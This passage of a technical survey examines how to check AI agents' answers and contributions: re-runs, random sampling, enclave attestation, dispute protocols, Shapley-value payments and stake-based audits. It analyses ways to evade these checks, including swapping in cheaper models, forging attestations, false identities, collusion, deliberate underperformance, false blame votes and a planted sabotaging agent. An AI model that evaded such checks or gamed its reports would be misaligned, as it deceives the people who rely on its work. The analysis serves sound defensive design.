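Agents face another difficulty because a verifier of Sable or FlashProve needs to see the prompt. The planner in the brokerage isn't supposed to read the client's file, but the specialist's prompt would contain the file's contents. An auditor with permission to read the file, or the firm's compliance staff, could check the proof instead. Song's design aims to hide parts of the prompt, such as a provider's own instructions, while still proving that the model used them.

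An answer can be wrong even when the prompt is accurate and the model is approved. If the model adds the client's orders incorrectly, the proof confirms that the committed model produced the wrong total. The planner can use the evaluator's scores to judge roughly how often to expect such mistakes on similar questions, but the scores don't guarantee that this answer is correct.

The proof also does not cover what the agent does next. The model may write "I will place an order for $120,000", but the program around it may send an order for $1.2 million or none at all. As with the range proofs, the order system would have to check that the order it sends matches the one in the proof.

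## Cheaper checks by re-running, sampling and secure hardware

Proving an answer with FlashProve takes at least 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, so few providers would prove every answer. Checks that need less computation give up the mathematical guarantee of soundness and rely on something else, such as a statistical difference between models, the votes of a committee or the assurances of a chip manufacturer.

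### Re-running the model

One way to check an answer is to re-run the same model on the same prompt, but rounding can change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even with no random choice of words. Its method therefore measures how large a mismatch is instead of requiring an exact match.

The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed beforehand, and the provider sends only its usual reply. The verifier runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the model's score for every possible token at each position. To choose a token, common inference software adds noise generated from the seed to each score and takes the highest total. The verifier can generate the same noise, so it can work out which token the provider should have chosen.

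Suppose the brokerage's specialist is describing a client's order, and the verifier's copy of the model gives these scores for the next word:

| Next word | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| suitable | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| risky | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| fine | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The word should be "risky". If the reply has "suitable" instead, the gap is only 0.1, which a rounding difference could explain, but a reply with "fine" has a gap of 2.3, which is much more suspicious. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages them all over many tokens, and compares the result with the average from honest runs on trusted machines.

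In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly separated honest replies from those of a model with weights compressed to 4 bits. When only the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8 bits, detection took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. More than 95% of tokens still match after such small changes, so a provider could probably degrade one short reply unnoticed, but not its whole service.

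The shared seed makes the test harder to beat. A simpler test measures only the probability the model assigns to each word in the reply. Karvonen and colleagues beat that test by adjusting the compressed model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, until the average probability looked right. The same trick didn't work against the test with a seed.

The method depends on a good sample of honest behaviour. When the researchers pooled honest runs from two types of GPU, the basic version of the test could no longer reliably detect a small change in temperature in the largest model they tried, with 30 billion parameters. Two popular programs for running that model also differed from each other about as much as the 8-bit memory differed from the original, so someone has to decide whether such a difference counts as honest.

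Providers can also send a "fingerprint", a few numbers computed from the model's internal activations. The fingerprint exposed the 4-bit model after only two tokens. But it doesn't show that the model generated the reply, because a provider could write the reply itself, run the correct model over it, and send genuine fingerprints.

For the task with a hundred requests, a re-run would take about as much GPU time as the original processing, which is seconds instead of the 16 minutes for FlashProve's proofs. But the verifier needs the model's weights and hardware that can run them, and it has to read the prompt. Re-running therefore suits an auditor of openly available models better than a planner that isn't allowed to see the client's file.

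Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a hybrid that would let an auditor check a re-run without reading the text.

1. When the planner sends the specialist a request, both sign a record with hashes of the input and the output. The specialist can't later substitute an input that would justify its answer, because the planner's signature wouldn't fit.
2. A replay service runs the specialist's declared model again on the recorded input.
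3. A prover makes a SNARK showing that the original output and the replay have the same character in at least an agreed share of positions.

Generating the proof takes 174 milliseconds for 1,024 characters and 750 milliseconds for 4,096. Verifying it takes about 1.3 milliseconds. The proof is fast because it covers only the comparison of two texts, not the model's computation.

The proof doesn't show that the declared model produced the replay. Zhou acknowledges this and leaves the auditor to trust the replay service. Zhou's formula for the comparison also doesn't tie either text to the hashes in the signed record, so a specialist that made its own proof could compare any text with an identical copy. Preventing this would require either the trusted service to make the proof or the proof to cover the hashes as well, which would take longer.

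The comparison is also weak, because one extra word near the start moves every later character out of position. Zhou ran nine commercial and open models repeatedly with random word choice turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its own earlier output in 98.7% of positions on average, but DeepSeek V3 matched in only 22.5% and Kimi K2.5 in 16.9%. Outputs from different models matched in 11.4% of positions. At the best single threshold, 14.6%, the rate of rejecting honest replays and the rate of accepting another model's output added up to 43%.

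Zhou suggests a threshold of 10% for prose, but the average match between different models is 11.4%, so a typical substitute would pass. Zhou mistakenly describes this average as well below the threshold. For code, which models reproduce more reliably, Zhou recommends a threshold of 98%.

Repeated replays give a better idea of an agent's general behaviour. If an agent passes 50 replays of randomly chosen requests, an auditor can be 99% confident that it would fail on no more than about 9% of similar requests. But a failure means only a match below the threshold, so the result is only as reliable as the threshold. Zhou also points out that one agent that nobody can replay weakens the check on every agent after it in the chain. Replaying the later agents shows only that they correctly processed whatever they received.

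### Opening a random part

A verifier without a large GPU can't re-run the whole model, but it can check a small part that the provider couldn't predict. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) do this with two commitments in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

1. A trusted party publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The provider runs the model and sends its answer with a commitment to every intermediate value in the computation.
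3. The verifier picks a random value in the last layer, then a random one among the values that feed into it, and so on back to the prompt.
4. The provider reveals the values on this path, all the values that feed into them, and the weights that connect them.
5. The verifier recalculates each value on the path and checks the revealed numbers against the commitments.

For example, if a value has inputs 2 and 3 with weights 4 and 5, the sum should be 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. (A real layer would also apply a fixed function to the sum.) If a provider ran another model, its intermediate values wouldn't fit the committed weights. The path has to run through every layer because similar models differ very little in the early layers, so an isolated check there would usually pass.

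With Llama-2-7B on a consumer GPU, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove an inference and 2.36 seconds to verify it. The new proofs are larger, at about 1.7 MB, or 3.4 MB with the weights, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. The difference in speed is only a rough guide, because the 5.8 milliseconds cover blocks of values with 64 rows, apparently one for each token, and the length of the text used for zkLLM isn't reported in the comparison.

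This check relies on the assumption that a different model produces different values along almost any path, rather than on soundness. Anchuri and colleagues tested this by comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 texts, and found measurable differences in every block of layers. They also tried to forge a matching set of intermediate values, and failed on about 3.5 million paths.

A dishonest provider could run the right model but alter a single value, which a random path would probably miss. The paper puts each path's chance of detecting the change at no more than 1 in N for a layer with N values. Llama-2-7B's main layers have 4,096 values, so the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching the change. The paper leaves protection against such attacks on language models as an open problem. For now, the method is better at catching a provider that uses a different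 model to save money than one that tampers with a particular answer. It also reveals some of the weights and intermediate values.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides the random check in the prompt instead. It applies when the provider already computes on encrypted prompts, for example through secure multi-party computation, and so can't read them. The user inserts three test tokens at random positions and sets the model's attention so that they don't affect the real prompt. The provider returns encrypted scores for every position. The user decrypts them and compares the scores for the test tokens with a table that a trusted party computed in advance.

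Rounding changed the scores by at most 10.9 in total. Every altered model, including one with a single extra step of training, differed by at least 471. A threshold of 15 to 20 therefore easily separates altered models from rounding differences.

The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, but it might skip a few and hope they aren't. With a prompt of 100 tokens, leaving out one at random would go unnoticed 97% of the time. If the provider did this for every token of a 100-token reply, and the test positions changed each time, it would save almost no computation and have about a 13% chance of never being caught.

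The test adds only three tokens of work, but the encryption is slow. Pal and colleagues estimate that their method, using the fast private system SIGMA, takes about a fifteenth as long as the best zero-knowledge method for one pass of Llama-2-7B. That is still far slower than ordinary inference. The check adds little work only for a user that already uses encryption for privacy, such as a specialist that wants to send a client's file to an outside provider.

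### Re-running only disputed answers

Another way to save money is to accept every answer provisionally and re-run only those that somebody disputes.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) makes the re-run exactly repeatable, so the parties can't argue about rounding. It fixes the type of GPU, the software versions, the order of additions and the random seed. In a test by Eigen Labs, the company behind the system, all 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs gave bit-for-bit identical results. Results from an A100 never matched those from an H100. The system's special arithmetic routines ran at 95–98% of normal speed.

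The provider signs hashes of each request and answer, encrypts both, and posts everything to a public store. During a fixed period, anyone can challenge the answer. If someone does, the system picks a committee, giving more weight to members with larger deposits. Each member decrypts the request inside an enclave, re-runs it and votes. If fewer than two-thirds of the votes confirm the provider's answer, the provider loses the deposit it posted beforehand (its stake), a penalty known as slashing.

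The design assumes that honest members hold at least two-thirds of the committee system's deposits. It also assumes that honest machines always get the same result from the same computation. During testing, faulty memory caused mismatches until Eigen Labs made sure error correction was on. An honest provider with the same fault could lose its stake.

The paper's privacy claim doesn't fit its description of the system. The paper says the provider never sees the unencrypted text, but the provider runs the model on the prompt and only then encrypts the prompt and the answer. Unless the provider also works inside an enclave, it can read both. Outsiders see only encrypted text and hashes, so they have little reason to challenge one answer over another. They would have to request re-runs at random, which the system allows as a cheaper audit without penalties.

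Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, allow different types of GPU and tolerate the rounding differences. The model's owner divides the model into small steps, such as one matrix multiplication. The owner then measures how much each step's output varies between honest machines, and publishes limits. Suppose a model has 1,000 steps and the parties split it into ten parts at a time:

1. A challenger re-runs the model and gets a result that differs from the provider's by more than the limit.
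2. The provider divides the computation into ten blocks of 100 steps and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
3. The challenger names the earliest block whose output is outside the limits. It thereby accepts the blocks before it, so both sides agree on this block's inputs.
4. They divide that block into ten blocks of ten steps, and then divide one of those into single steps.
5. An adjudicator checks the one step that remains.

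The adjudicator can calculate the largest error that correct rounding could cause in that step. Applying this limit requires no vote, but it leaves a dishonest provider a lot of room to alter values. The measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models, but applying them requires a committee with an honest majority. Yao and colleagues simulated a provider that altered intermediate values as far as the limits allowed. Under the calculated limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B changed the result. None succeeded under the measured limits, and the test raised no false alarms.

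Recording the computation added only 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time. The tests used 32-bit numbers, but providers usually serve models at 16 bits or fewer. Rounding errors are larger at lower precision, so the limits would probably have to be looser. TAO is also meant for models with public weights, because a challenger must be able to re-run them.

In both systems, a false answer stands unless somebody challenges it in time. A TAO challenger needs hardware comparable to the provider's and has to run the model to find out whether there is anything to challenge. The planner must either wait for the challenge period to end or act on an answer that a committee may later overturn.

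### Enclaves

An enclave can supply its evidence with the answer, so the planner can check the evidence before placing the order. The provider loads the model and its serving software into the enclave. If the attested program also checks a hash of the weights and signs each answer with a key that never leaves the enclave, the planner can link an answer to a particular model without needing the weights or a GPU.

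Using a secure enclave disrupts ordinary service the least of these methods. Grigor and colleagues estimate that it adds at most 30% to the time. The provider doesn't need an integer version of its model and can keep the weights secret. The enclave also hides the client's file from the people who run the machine.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute already handle some AI requests from people's devices on attested servers, mainly to keep personal data from the companies' own staff. Nvidia has built the necessary protection into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. But Zhou notes that most commercial language-model services don't offer attestation, so a planner usually can't demand it.

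The main weakness of secure hardware is that the provider often owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, so the device can recognise old values or put them back. TEE.fail used equipment built for under $1,000 to recover keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, a provider could run any model and sign a report that the approved one was running in an enclave. Intel and AMD do not claim that their enclaves protect against physical attacks of this kind.

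Some attacks don't require opening the machine. In a side-channel attack, another program on the same computer infers secrets from timing or patterns of memory use. StackWarp, which researchers disclosed in January 2026, lets whoever controls an AMD server interfere with a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD has released patches, but a verifier has to check that the provider installed them.

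In EigenAI, a broken enclave could do more harm than a wrong vote. The system splits its decryption key among several computers, which release their shares to any enclave with a valid attestation. A committee member that could forge an attestation might collect the whole key and read every request that providers had encrypted under it.

Attestation is therefore most convincing when the machine is in a data centre whose owner gains nothing from a false answer. The brokerage could also combine attestation with re-running. The planner could require an attestation before each order, and an auditor with access to the model could later re-run a random sample of answers with their original seeds. A forged attestation would get a cheaper model past the planner, but it wouldn't make that model's replies match the re-run.

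| Check | Added cost | When the result comes | Who can read the prompt | Whom or what the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (FlashProve) | 72–94 times the GPU time of serving | Seconds to a minute or more after the answer | Provider and verifier | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Re-run with a shared seed | One pass of the model per reply checked | After hundreds or thousands of tokens | Provider and verifier | The machines used for calibration |
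| Replay with a proof of matching | One re-run, plus 0.2–0.75 seconds | After the replay | Provider and replay service | The replay service and the choice of threshold |
| Random path through the model | Milliseconds, and up to 3.4 MB per path | Almost at once | Provider and verifier | Whoever published the commitment to the weights, and the assumption that substitute models differ |
| Test tokens in an encrypted prompt | Three tokens, on top of slow private computation | With the answer | Only the user | The encryption method and whoever computed the table |
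| Exact re-run by a committee | 2–5% slower arithmetic, plus re-runs of disputed answers | After the challenge period | Provider and the committee's enclaves | Holders of two-thirds of the deposits, and the enclaves' manufacturer |
| Dispute over a single step | 0.3% longer response, plus the challenger's re-run | After the challenge period | Provider and challenger | At least one active challenger and most of the committee |
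| Enclave | Up to 30% more time | With the answer | Nobody outside the enclave, if it holds | The manufacturer and whoever has physical access |

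## Proofs of each agent's contribution to joint work

The checks so far concern one agent's answer. When several agents share the payment for a job, each has a reason to overstate its contribution and, if the job goes wrong, to blame another. Even a complete and genuine log can't settle who deserves the credit or blame, because it doesn't show how the job would have gone without a particular agent.

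### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published the best-known formula for dividing a joint result among the members of a group. A member's Shapley value is the average value it adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose three agents sell an investment report. A data agent collects figures, an analyst interprets them, and a checker corrects mistakes. The report sells for $120, or for $60 without the checker's work. It is worth nothing if either the data agent's or the analyst's work is missing.

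| Order of joining | Data agent adds | Analyst adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data agent, analyst, checker | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Data agent, checker, analyst | $0 | $120 | $0 |
| Analyst, data agent, checker | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Analyst, checker, data agent | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| Checker, data agent, analyst | $0 | $120 | $0 |
| Checker, analyst, data agent | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$50** | **$50** | **$20** |

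The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here φᵢ is agent i's share, n is the number of agents, and v(S) is the value that a group S, called a coalition, produces by itself. The sum runs over every coalition that doesn't include i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such coalitions the same size as S. For the checker, the only nonzero term comes from the coalition of the data agent and the analyst, and it gives $60/3 = $20.

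Shapley's rule is the only one that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and an agent's shares from two separate jobs add up to its share of the two combined. The rule is difficult to apply because somebody has to know the value of every coalition, and n agents have 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one.

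### How DAO-Agent pays

*DAO-Agent* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying agents their Shapley values through a blockchain. Calculating these values on the blockchain would be expensive because every step incurs a fee, measured in units called gas. A coordinator therefore calculates them off the blockchain and proves that it did so correctly.

1. Every coalition carries out the task separately. In the example, the data agent and the analyst would produce a report without the checker, and so on.
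2. The system hashes each agent's output from each run. It stores the hashes on a public file network and records their address on the blockchain.
3. An evaluation function scores each run, and a hash of the score also goes on the blockchain. The algorithm doesn't specify who runs this function.
4. The coordinator compares the outputs and scores with the recorded hashes, and calculates the shares.
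5. The coordinator makes a zero-knowledge proof that the outputs match their hashes, the scores match theirs, the shares follow from the scores by Shapley's formula, and the shares add up to the score of the full group.
6. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, checks the proof and pays the agents.

The coordinator first makes a STARK, a type of proof that needs no trusted setup but takes up tens of kilobytes. It then makes a much shorter proof, a SNARK, that the STARK is valid.

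The outputs and scores are supposed to stay private. But the method as printed hashes each score without a random number, so outsiders could guess the score, as with the message types in Jing and Qi's audit.

### The trading experiment

Xia and colleagues tested the system with groups of 4, 6, 8 and 10 agents that traded the cryptocurrency ether on price data from 2022 to 2024. Each group had two data analysts, one decision-maker, and one to seven agents that offered views on the market. A coalition's score came from its Sharpe ratio, which compares its trading return with how much that return fluctuated.

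| Agents | Coalitions | Time to make the proof | Gas to calculate shares on the blockchain | Gas to verify the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4.2 minutes | 367,000 | 27,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 4.6 minutes | 1.33 million | 27,000 |
| 8 | 256 | 8.5 minutes | 6.35 million | 27,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 12.1 minutes | 28.6 million | 27,000 |

Verification took about 0.36 seconds at every size. For ten agents, it used 99.9% less gas than calculating the shares on the blockchain.

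That saving leaves out the gas needed to record commitments on the blockchain. The algorithm records two for every coalition, or about 2,000 for ten agents. Even if each used only 27,000 gas, together they would use about 55 million, nearly twice as much as the calculation that the proof replaces. Dividing the payment for one job among ten agents would also require running the job 1,023 times, once for each coalition. For larger groups, the paper suggests estimating the shares from a random sample. The proof would then also have to show that the coordinator hadn't picked a sample that favoured one of the agents.

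The experiment measured only the cost of the proofs. The paper doesn't report what share any agent received, and nobody tried to cheat.

### Is honesty the best strategy?

The paper claims that honest participation is "weakly dominant", meaning that no other strategy ever pays an agent more, whatever the others do. Its short proof considers two ways to cheat. An agent could change its output after committing to it, or someone could tamper with the calculation. Either would fail a check, and the cheat would earn nothing. (As the algorithm is printed, a failed check cancels the whole payment, so the honest agents would go unpaid too.)

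Other ways to cheat pass every check. The table shows six changes to the investment report, and the coordinator could make a valid proof for each.

| What happens | Data agent | Analyst | Checker | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | $50 | $50 | $20 | – |
| Someone records the $60 score as $0 | $40 | $40 | $40 | – |
| The analyst fails on purpose when the checker is absent | $40 | $40 | $40 | – |
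| The checker does no work | $30 | $30 | $0 | – |
| The data agent splits into two identities | $70 | $35 | $15 | – |
| The data agent submits its data twice under two identities | $30 | $65 | $25 | – |
| Another agent copies the data | $15 | $65 | $25 | $15 |

The false score doubles the checker's pay. The proof shows that a score matches its hash, but it doesn't recalculate the score from the outputs, so whoever runs the evaluation function can decide the shares. Even an honest evaluation may use a poor measure, since a high Sharpe ratio on past prices could be luck.

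In the next case, all the outputs and scores are genuine. The analyst spoils the report that it and the data agent make without the checker, which makes the checker look indispensable. The analyst loses $10 and the checker gains $20, so the two can split a net gain of $10 at the data agent's expense. The paper gives a limit on what colluding agents can gain, but for two agents out of three, the first term of that limit alone is $80.

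The paper also lists reduced effort as a threat, but its proof leaves out the cost of effort. Suppose the checker's work costs $30 in computing and adds $60 to the price of the report, for a net gain of $30 to the group. The checker receives only $20 for the work, so it would lose $10 by doing it. It does better by committing to a blank page, which the system would hash and score like any other output.

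These examples contradict the claim of weak dominance unless somebody also guarantees honest scoring, independent agents, full effort and one identity per owner. The proof guarantees only that agents can't change their outputs after committing to them and that the shares are calculated correctly from the scores.

### Second identities and copied work

The data agent gains $20 by splitting into two identities. One could supply the prices and the other the company accounts, each useless to the analyst without the other, so both would count as essential contributors. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no system can both follow the Shapley value exactly for the identities it sees and remove every gain from false names. If n agents are all essential and one splits into k essential identities, its total share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). If one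 of two agents splits in two, its share rises from a half to two-thirds.

Splitting votes among more identities can reduce a voter's power. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives an example in which two voters have five votes each and a decision needs six. Each voter has half the power by Shapley's measure. If one splits its votes between two identities, its share rises to two-thirds. If it splits them among five, its share falls to a sixth, because the other voter then needs only one of the five.

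The same reasoning explains why the data agent loses $20 by submitting its data twice. Either copy is enough, so neither seems essential, and the analyst gets most of the $20. An agent with two interchangeable sources would therefore do better to hide one. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) describes a similar case where a contributor gets a third of the total if it declares two substitutes and half if it withholds one. The paper recommends a modified formula, the anonymity-proof Shapley value, that removes the advantage of withholding.

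An agent can earn more by duplicating its work when that work overlaps with other agents' work. Suppose three agents look for the same error, and finding it is worth $120 however many of them succeed. If all three find it, each gets $40. If one reports it again under a second identity, there are four equal shares of $30 and that agent collects $60. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves more generally that an agent paid by Shapley value never loses by duplicating its work when each contribution adds less the more the group already has and an exact copy adds nothing.

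A different agent that copies the data earns $15 for no work, while the original data agent's pay falls from $50 to $15. In DAO-Agent, the copier would need the data even in runs that exclude the data agent, but it could save the data from an earlier run. The paper describes nothing to prevent this. Comparing hashes would expose an exact copy, but not a reworded one. Commitment times show who committed first, but that could be the copier.

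DAO-Agent registers agents through its smart contract, but the paper doesn't describe a check on who owns them. If a trusted issuer certified each agent's owner, the coordinator could treat all of one owner's agents as a single contributor. The data agent would then get $50 no matter how many identities it used. This wouldn't stop copying or collusion between different owners.

### Paying for a document before seeing it

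Yao and colleagues' scheme for compensating retrieval avoids dividing a joint result. An agent that needs information compares documents from several sellers and buys the best. The buyer needs to judge a document before paying, but a seller that shows its document first may never get paid.

1. The buyer sends its query to each seller.
2. Each seller encrypts a document so that only the buyer and that seller together can decrypt it.
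3. The buyer calculates a relevance score and a hash for each document while it is still encrypted. Homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on encrypted data, makes this possible.
4. The buyer and each seller jointly decrypt only the score and the hash. The seller first checks that they don't reveal too much.
5. The winning seller encrypts its document again with an ordinary key. It sends the result with a SNARK showing that the key will unlock a document with the same hash.
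6. The buyer locks its payment in a smart contract. The seller can collect it only by publishing the key, which the buyer then uses to read the document. If the seller misses the deadline, the buyer gets a refund.

The buyer calculates the score itself from the encrypted document, which ties the score to the document more firmly than in DAO-Agent. The seller can't deliver a different document afterwards. Offering the same document under several names wouldn't help a seller much, because the buyer can compare the hashes before it pays.

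The score may still be a poor guide to the document's value. The test version uses a dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. For the query (1, 2), a document represented by (3, 1) scores 5, while (30, 10) scores 50. A seller could raise its score by inflating its numbers, and the paper doesn't describe a limit on them. The buyer could also find a short answer, such as a single price, without paying, by checking guesses against the hash.

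The scheme is far from practical for real documents. Yao and colleagues tested the scoring phase on random data of 2 to 32 bytes. With 32 bytes, about the length of a short phrase, that phase took 106 seconds, including 87 seconds to compute the hash under encryption. The SNARK took only seconds. On a public test network, locking the payment took about 14 seconds and collecting it took about 11.

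Collecting the payment used 75,230 gas, although the contract only had to check one hash and pay one seller. That makes DAO-Agent's 27,000 gas look too low for checking a full proof and paying ten agents.

### Finding the culprit by vote

When a joint job fails, the people responsible for it may want to know which agent caused the failure. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) puts this question to the agents and uses no cryptography. A language model first lists the parts of the system where a failure could start, including people and equipment. Each agent then reviews its own part of the log, writes an assessment of itself and the others, and votes in private. A program counts the votes.

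The researchers compared this with a single language model that read the whole log. They tested both on 121 naturally occurring failures from the Who&When benchmark and on faults planted in simulations of a rehabilitation clinic and a trading firm. The table shows how often each method identified exactly the right culprits, with the agents' votes listed first.

| Test | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
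|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 55% against 31% | 48% against 40% | 50% against 36% |
| Rehabilitation clinic | 63% against 17% | 47% against 32% | 31% against 13% |
| Trading firm | 85% against 54% | 83% against 33% | 67% against 40% |

The votes did better in all nine comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one (GPT-OSS 120B on Who&When). But the comparison favors the votes, because the program gets the true number of culprits from the benchmark and names that many, while the single model has to determine how many to name. The votes also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens in the two simulations.

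In the trading firm, letting the agents read one another's assessments before voting made the results much worse, and accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two of the three models. The firm's data feed contained a harmless oddity, financial results dated after the day of the simulation, and many agents mentioned it. After reading about it, agents often kept their own suspect but also named the analyst who had used the feed, and that analyst won the vote. Letting the agents question one another recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

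POIROT's agents had no apparent reason to lie. The paper describes no reward or penalty for how they voted, and the prompts told them to be objective and to acknowledge their own mistakes. The results therefore show that agents can often recognise a fault, but not that they would admit to one if it cost them money. To protect its pay, a guilty agent could vote for another agent. In the clinic, which has only three agents, a guilty agent with a second identity would hold two of the four votes. Cryptography could show that nobody had altered or miscounted the votes, but not that the votes were sincere.

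One planted fault did resemble deliberate sabotage. An agent in the trading firm was supposed to make the case for an investment, and appeared to do so while undermining it. Even when the agents voted independently, they identified this agent as the culprit in only about 6 of 51 runs.

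## How much checking makes honest reporting pay

An agent paid a share of the fee may gain by overstating its work, and a provider may gain by advertising a strong model and running a weak one. Requiring a proof with every claim would remove the opportunity. Occasional checks can also work if a false report costs more on average than it earns. Economic models show how much checking this takes and why checkers need an incentive to do it.

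### A market where every agent claims to be reliable

Mittal treats advertised ability as a market for lemons. Suppose half of all specialist agents are right 92% of the time and the other half 55%, the accuracy figures in Mittal's simulation. A planner would pay 92 cents per job for a reliable agent and 55 cents for an unreliable one. Both publish the same Agent Card, so the planner offers the average, 73.5 cents. If reliability costs an agent 20 cents more per job, the reliable agent keeps 53.5 cents and the unreliable one keeps 73.5. Agents stop paying for reliability and the price falls to 55 cents, even though the planner would have paid 37 cents more for an improvement that cost 20.

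Better wording on the card can't fix this, because unreliable agents would copy for free any phrase that led planners to pay more. This happened in the *Toolflation* market under one of its five seller models, although those sellers could change only their descriptions, not the tools.

Errors compound when agents delegate to one another. If errors are independent, the earlier chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, is right about 61% of the time (0.85³), and a chain of five agents, each right 55% of the time, is right only 5% of the time. Checks therefore help more in longer chains. If a check after each of the three agents caught and corrected half of that agent's errors, each step would be right 92.5% of the time and the whole chain about 79%.

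Mittal's remedy is a "Trust Layer" on top of the existing protocols, with three parts:

- **A fuller description.** The agent might state that it is right 91% of the time on a named benchmark, that accuracy drops beyond 8,000 tokens, which version of the model it runs, and that the claim expires in thirty days.
- **Tests.** A planner can send a task whose answer it already knows. An independent evaluator can also run a public benchmark and sign the full transcript, so that anyone can repeat the test.
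- **A track record.** Results from real jobs raise or lower the agent's standing, and a change of model cancels the old evidence.

A test separates reliable agents from unreliable ones only if faking a pass costs an unreliable agent more than it gains, and a reliable agent still finds the test worth taking. In the example, an unreliable agent gains 37 cents a job by passing for a reliable one, so faking a pass has to cost it more than that. In Mittal's simulation, the market kept working once faking cost more than it gained. The simulation contains no language models and only illustrates the formulas.

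A track record discourages faking because an agent that planners catch loses its future premium. By Mittal's rough formula, an agent with a 95% chance of staying in the market each period would stop overclaiming if planners caught it in more than about one period in nineteen. Mittal concedes that none of this works where nobody can check the answers, or where an agent can start again under a new name.

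### Audits backed by a stake

A stake makes the cost of a false report explicit. Suppose a provider earns 4 cents per answer and could save 1 cent by secretly using a cheaper model. An auditor re-runs one answer in a hundred, and a provider that fails an audit forfeits a fifth of its stake.

Let r be the fee, Δ the saving, c the audit probability, S the stake and α the share forfeited. An honest answer earns r. A cheating answer earns r + Δ, less an expected penalty of c × αS. Honesty pays at least as well when

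cαS ≥ Δ

In the example, 0.01 × 0.2 × S must be at least 1 cent, so the stake S must be at least $5. Auditing one answer in ten would reduce the minimum to 50 cents, and auditing one in a thousand would raise it to $50.

This test treats each answer as if it were the only one. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, examine what happens when one stake backs a long series of answers. ("Restaking" means using a deposit that already secures the Ethereum blockchain to back a second service.) Each failed audit shrinks the stake, so the next penalty is smaller, but the saving from cheating stays the same. A provider that cheated on all of 1,000 answers would fail about ten audits and save $10, while losing at most its $5 stake.

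To correct the test, Shang and colleagues add δ, roughly the chance that the provider is still in business in the next round. A provider that always cheats saves Δ/(1 − δ) in total. Its expected stake shrinks by a fraction cα each round, so its expected penalties add up to cαS/(1 − δ + δcα). Honesty pays at least as well as constant cheating when

S ≥ Δ/(cα) + Δ × δ/(1 − δ)

The first term is the old requirement of $5. The second is the saving multiplied by the expected number of future rounds. The stake therefore has to cover everything the provider could expect to save later.

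| Chance of continuing (δ) | Expected future rounds | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | $5.19 |
| 0.995 | 199 | $6.99 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | $104.99 |

How much this matters depends on what counts as a round. Shang and colleagues treat one day as a round and set δ between 0.92 and 0.98. But they also estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day, which implies a δ of 0.985 to 0.995 and would raise the extra stake to between 13% and 40%. They also note that a provider may give 10,000 to a million answers before it leaves. If it can cheat on each one, the last row of the table applies better.

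The paper's most striking claim is less well supported. It estimates that cheating would raise a provider's profit by 1.5% to 8% in three existing systems, including EigenAI, which re-runs disputed answers. But the formula behind that estimate assumes a stake that only just passes the one-round test, whereas the paper reports stakes of at least 1,000 times the fee. With EigenAI's 1% audit rate and 20% forfeiture, the expected penalty for each false answer would start at twice the fee or more, while the provider would save at most 0.4 times the fee. At the paper's values of δ, constant cheating would lose money.

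Expelling providers whose stake runs low would help more than the paper suggests. Shang and colleagues find that expulsion makes almost no difference, because a provider in their model usually leaves before it has failed enough audits. But a cheating provider that expected to give 10,000 answers would stay long enough to be expelled. If expulsion came when its stake fell below a tenth of the original, it would be out after eleven failed audits, or about 1,100 answers. It would have saved $11 by cheating, but lost $4.57 of its stake and the profit on the other 8,900 answers. Even if that profit were only a tenth of a cent per answer, honesty would pay better, provided that the cheat couldn't return under a new name.

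Taking the whole stake at the first failed audit closes the gap completely, but audits sometimes fail honest providers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that the check in *VeriLLM*, a system in which independent machines re-run one another's answers, wrongly rejects 1.9% of honest runs. At that rate, with one audit per hundred answers, an honest provider would lose its entire stake about once every 5,300 answers.

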